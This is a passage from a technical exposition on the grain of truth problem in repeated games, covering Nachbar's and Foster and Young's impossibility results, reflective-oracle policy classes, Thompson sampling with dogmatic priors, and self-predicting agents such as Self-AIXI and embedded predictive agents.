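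Leike and colleagues point out that the class stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. To see why, suppose agent 1 assigns probability 4/5 to g₁ and 1/5 to tit for tat.

| Agent 1's plan | Value against g₁ | Value against tit for tat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cooperate until agent 2 defects, then always defect | 11.1 | 30 | 14.88 |
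| Cooperate, then defect; cooperate from round 3 on if agent 2 cooperated in round 2, otherwise always defect | 12 | 28.47 | 15.29 |

The last plan is optimal. In round 2, g₁ defects and tit for tat cooperates, so agent 1 can defect in that round and still learn which opponent it faces.

This plan is outside the enlarged class. It cooperates in round 3 after its own defection, which no grim trigger does, and it defects in round 2 against an opponent that has just cooperated, which tit for tat never does. If we add the plan to the class, new priors become possible, and the policies that are optimal under them may again lie outside the class. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

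### Why large classes usually fail

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized this to a theorem that no beliefs satisfy learnability, consistency and a diversity condition all at once.

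In matching pennies, for example, suppose a class of policies contains an optimal policy for agent 1, and this policy is deterministic. If the class is diverse enough, it also contains a policy for agent 2 that works out agent 1's next action and shows the side that beats it, so agent 1 loses every round. But if agent 1 can learn to predict every policy in the class, it learns to predict this one and starts to win. This is a contradiction, so the class can't contain the optimal policy.

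Wyeth and colleagues list the conditions that conflict when no action is weakly dominant in a single round and a player does worse if it has to reveal a deterministic choice first:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Learnability | each agent learns to predict the others' actions |
| Caution and symmetry | simple changes to a policy, such as renaming its actions, give another policy in the class |
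| Purity | for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability |
| Consistency | each agent always has an ε-best response in the class |

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet the requirements on the game because defecting is dominant in a single round, so the grim triggers are not a counterexample.

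Norman (2022) replies that to converge to equilibrium, agents only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in the class. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which the agents want to match each other's choices.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumption about priors. They start from matching pennies and add a small random amount to each payoff. Each player knows only its own payoffs, which stay the same throughout the repeated game. The players discount the future, act optimally given their forecasts, and learn only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near a Nash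 equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both forecasts are accurate, at least one player has to randomize, because otherwise one of them could see that it was about to lose and would switch. A player randomizes only if it is indifferent between heads and tails. If agent 1 gets a private bonus b for showing heads, it is indifferent only when it thinks agent 2 will show heads with probability exactly (1 − b)/2. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and so at most that many possible forecasts. If b is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that it fits any of them exactly is zero.

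Foster and Young show that when players also care about later rounds, accurate forecasts would force both to randomize for many rounds in a row. They then show that payoffs that would make a player indifferent for that long have probability zero.

In Harsanyi's argument, by contrast, private bonuses explained why opponents seem to randomize, and a forecast only had to be right on average over all the bonuses an opponent might have. In a repeated game, the opponent keeps the same bonus, and Foster and Young show that such a forecast is poor for almost every opponent. An outside observer may still see regular behaviour. If each player in matching pennies expects the other to show heads as often as in the past and plays a best response, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though neither player ever predicts the other well.

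### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem using the class of policies that programs with a shared reflective oracle can compute. This class contains all computable policies and, by the comparison method described earlier, optimal responses to any beliefs that such programs can compute. The solution still needs a prior that covers the whole class and leads to forecasts that one of these programs can compute.

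We number all programs that can consult the oracle. Each defines a policy, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt. (We couldn't do this with ordinary programs, because no program can list exactly those that always halt.) Let wₖ be the prior probability of policy k, and let Aₖ(h) be the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the actions in the history h. After h, a Bayesian forecasts the action a with probability

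(sum of wₖ × Aₖ(h, a) over all k)/(sum of wₖ × Aₖ(h) over all k).

If the weights are computable and add up to 1, a program can use the oracle to estimate this ratio to any desired accuracy. The denominator is never zero, because some policies in the class give every action a positive probability. The forecast is therefore also a policy in the class.

The simplicity priors of algorithmic information theory, which favour short programs, are harder to use. Their weights add up to less than 1, so each must be divided by their sum to give a probability. A program can approximate the weights and their sum only from below. Underestimating the sum makes the result too high, so a program can't approximate the probabilities from below.

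Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that refers to itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. After the history h, Q outputs the action a with probability

(sum of wₖ × Aₖ(h, a) over all k)/A_Q(h),

where A_Q(h) is the product of the probabilities that the oracle assigns to Q's own earlier actions. Q finds these by halving intervals, without running itself, so it can approximate the whole ratio from below. If Q sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action, which can only raise the probabilities of the actions. Multiplying by A_Q(h) therefore gives

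A_Q(h, a) ≥ sum of wₖ × Aₖ(h, a) over all k.

So the completed policy of Q gives every sequence of actions at least wₖ times the probability that policy k gives it. Q is also on the list of programs, so the mixture includes Q's own completed policy.

Suppose that each player in a repeated game with computable payoffs uses this mixture as its belief about every opponent. Each player has an optimal policy in the class, and the mixture gives that policy positive probability, which is called a grain of truth. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, both therefore randomize almost evenly. Although a Bayesian agent always has a deterministic optimal policy, that policy may not belong to the class.

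The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues had already suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it neither proved this nor constructed the class explicitly, and it wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. It did address games with unknown rules.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates the purity condition. One policy in the class asks the oracle, in round n, whether the nth program is more likely to choose action 1 than action 0, then chooses 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Every deterministic policy in the class has some number n, and in round n this policy is certain to act differently from it. In the round that matches its own number, the policy asks about itself and does the opposite of the answer, as in the liar paradox, so it has to randomize.

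Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the class of policies is countable, so it can't include a policy for every real-valued payoff. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's choices for programs that don't halt affect the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Limiting the class to countably many policies is a real restriction, since almost all numbers in a continuous range are uncomputable, but it matters less if the players are programs whose payoffs someone has written down. The assumption that all players share one oracle is more demanding, because a player with a different oracle may have a policy outside the class.

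### When the rules are unknown too

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game. If they also have to learn its rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues trace this to environments where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. A Bayesian agent avoids actions it thinks might be dangerous, so it may never find out that they are safe.

Suppose agent 1 in matching pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1, who wants the coins to match, wins two rounds out of three. Neither policy is a best response, because agent 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and agent 2 could do so by repeating "tails, tails, heads". But both can be optimal given the following prior:

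- With probability 0.8, the environment is a trap. It behaves as usual while the agent keeps to its sequence, but from the first departure on, the reward is always 0.
- With probability 0.1, the game is ordinary matching pennies against an opponent that repeats its present sequence whatever happens.
- The remaining 0.1 covers every other environment in the class.

While the agent keeps to its sequence, the first two hypotheses predict everything correctly, so their probabilities never fall. With γ = 0.9 and values multiplied by 0.1, winning every round is worth 1. Departing from the sequence is then worth at most 0.2. Keeping to it is worth at least 0.27 to agent 2, even just after a win, when the wait for its next win is longest. Agent 1 wins more often, so it has even less reason to depart. Both agents therefore keep to their sequences forever.

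Researchers call such a prior dogmatic. The prior couldn't have this effect if agent 2 knew the rules, because agent 2 could guarantee itself a win half the time by tossing a coin, whatever it believed about its opponent.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes agents explore more. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows an optimal policy for that environment until the remaining discount weight falls to a given fraction of what it was at the draw. Then it draws again. With γ = 0.9, this takes 7 rounds for a fraction of one half and 44 for one percent. The fraction has to shrink towards 0 over time, so the agent follows each policy for longer.

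In the example, agent 2 initially draws ordinary matching pennies about one time in ten. When it does, it shows tails while agent 1 shows heads, wins, and so learns that there is no trap.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if the prior is computable and adds up to 1, a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling over all environments that such programs can compute. Each agent's subjective environment, which includes the other agents' sampling, therefore belongs to the class being sampled. Known results for single agents then imply that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value available approaches 0. If the expected gap is 0.01, for example, the chance of a gap above 0.1 is at most 10 percent. So for every ε above 0, the probability that each agent is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know that other agents exist, and with the limit-computable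 oracle their policies are limit computable.

This guarantee compares the agent with the best policy starting from its current history. If the trap were real, a sampling agent would eventually fall into it. Every policy would then be worth 0, so the gap between the agent's policy and the best one would also be 0, and the agent would count as having learned to act optimally.

### Histories that never occur

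Both convergence results also leave open what the agents would do after histories that never occur. As in a subjective equilibrium, a false belief can last forever if play never tests it. Two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may always cooperate because each believes that the other plays grim trigger, even if agent 2 would in fact forgive any defection. Their play still matches that of an equilibrium in which both agents really play grim trigger, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only this match.

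For the same reason, the theorem doesn't give subgame perfection. Thompson sampling tests some of these beliefs, but its guarantee also covers only the histories the agents reach.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents so far are uncertain about one another but choose their own future actions by planning. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is also uncertain about its own policy. It is named after AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that plans optimally given a prior over all computable environments. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. It estimates the value of taking each possible next action and then behaving as the policy mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

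This replaces a search through all possible plans with a prediction. Wyeth and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning systems that train a model on the results of earlier searches to guide later ones. They also suggest it resembles human planning, since people plan without knowing which policy they will eventually follow.

A poor self-model can mislead such an agent. Suppose that each day of work has a reward of −0.2, and that working both today and tomorrow brings a further reward of 1 at the end, while working on only one day brings nothing further. Ignoring discounting, if the agent thinks that it would work tomorrow with probability s, working today is worth −0.2 + 0.8s. If s is below 1/4, it doesn't start, so it never observes that it would have finished once only the second day's work remained, when working would be worth 0.8.

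Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, assuming the agent's actual policy belongs to the class its self-model covers. They didn't construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle-computable policies form one, so the agent can assign its own policy positive prior probability (a "grain of truth"). The convergence argument also needs a technical condition on behaviour off the agent's usual path, which Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has established for any class.

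Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the original paper that does not update the self-model on the action being considered. They note that this formula would make the agent a causal decision theorist for one step. The corrected formula makes it an evidential decision theorist, which considers what an action reveals as well as what it causes.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop this second view for several agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself as well as its environment, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. This was impossible in the subjective environment defined earlier, because the factors from the agent's own policy cancelled.

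Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It receives 3 if the copy cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. It considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, so the chance that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that chance is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 and defecting 1 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.54. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't change what its copy does, and that defecting brings 1 more in either universe.

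Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium notions for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the agents' actual similarities. Copies of the same agent can satisfy both definitions by cooperating in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

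Agents with a grain of truth provably converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and reflective oracles can be used to construct a class in which this condition holds. The agents' prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so the prior leads each agent to expect some similarity between itself and others.

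The agent may lose this expectation with experience. In the example with two universes, it soon learns which one it is in. It then learns nothing new from its next action, and defecting is better by 1 again. With a richer prior, the correlation can last, because universes in which both copies are about to start defecting may always remain possible, and a defection would be evidence for one of them. But an agent that keeps cooperating for this reason never observes how its copy behaves when the agent itself defects, so it cannot correct a mistaken belief about this.
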